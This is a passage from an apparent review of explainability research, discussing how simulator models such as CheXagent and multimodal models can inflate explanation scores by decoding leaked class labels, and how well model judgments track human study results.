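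ConSim addressed this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations then helped more, but they could do so by revealing which class each label stood for. To demonstrate this, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* introduced an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a text the classifier labels "Class_0". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every other concept method.

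A researcher relying on such scores could conclude that an explanation is informative even if the simulator didn't need it or only decoded a label from it. The paper recommends including more of the classifier's errors, using several simulators and testing an explanation that only leaks the label. Its simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they might also solve the task better directly.

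### Simulated participants for image classifiers

The same problems could easily arise with images. Most lay people can't name CUB's birds, but a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, may recognise many of them. It could still classify the photo if the species names were hidden. If the explanation includes photos of the predicted species, as ProtoPNet's does, the multimodal model could also use them to work out which species each anonymous label stands for.

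*WeNLEX* (2026), a partial counterpart to ConSim in medical imaging, evaluates written explanations of a chest x-ray classifier using a second model, CheXagent, in place of a person. CheXagent predicts whether a finding is present from the explanation alone, the x-ray alone, or both. The x-ray-only condition shows how well it does without the explanation. But in the other two conditions CheXagent is given the explanation when it answers, so a sentence that names the finding can give away the label.

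*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compared 14 multimodal models with people across five earlier studies of explanations. The studies included teaching people about blood alcohol levels and explaining film recommendations, but none involved an image classifier. The models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

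This agreement is less impressive because three of the five comparisons had only three conditions to rank. Half the time, a random ranking of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct ranking. Agreement was also less reliable when human participants' results were similar across conditions, which is common in studies of image classifiers.

Models may be even worse at imitating people's individual reactions to what they see. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models' answers about how short videos engaged the senses matched viewers' reports much less closely than those reports matched each other. Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to shortlist explanation methods, then testing those methods on people.
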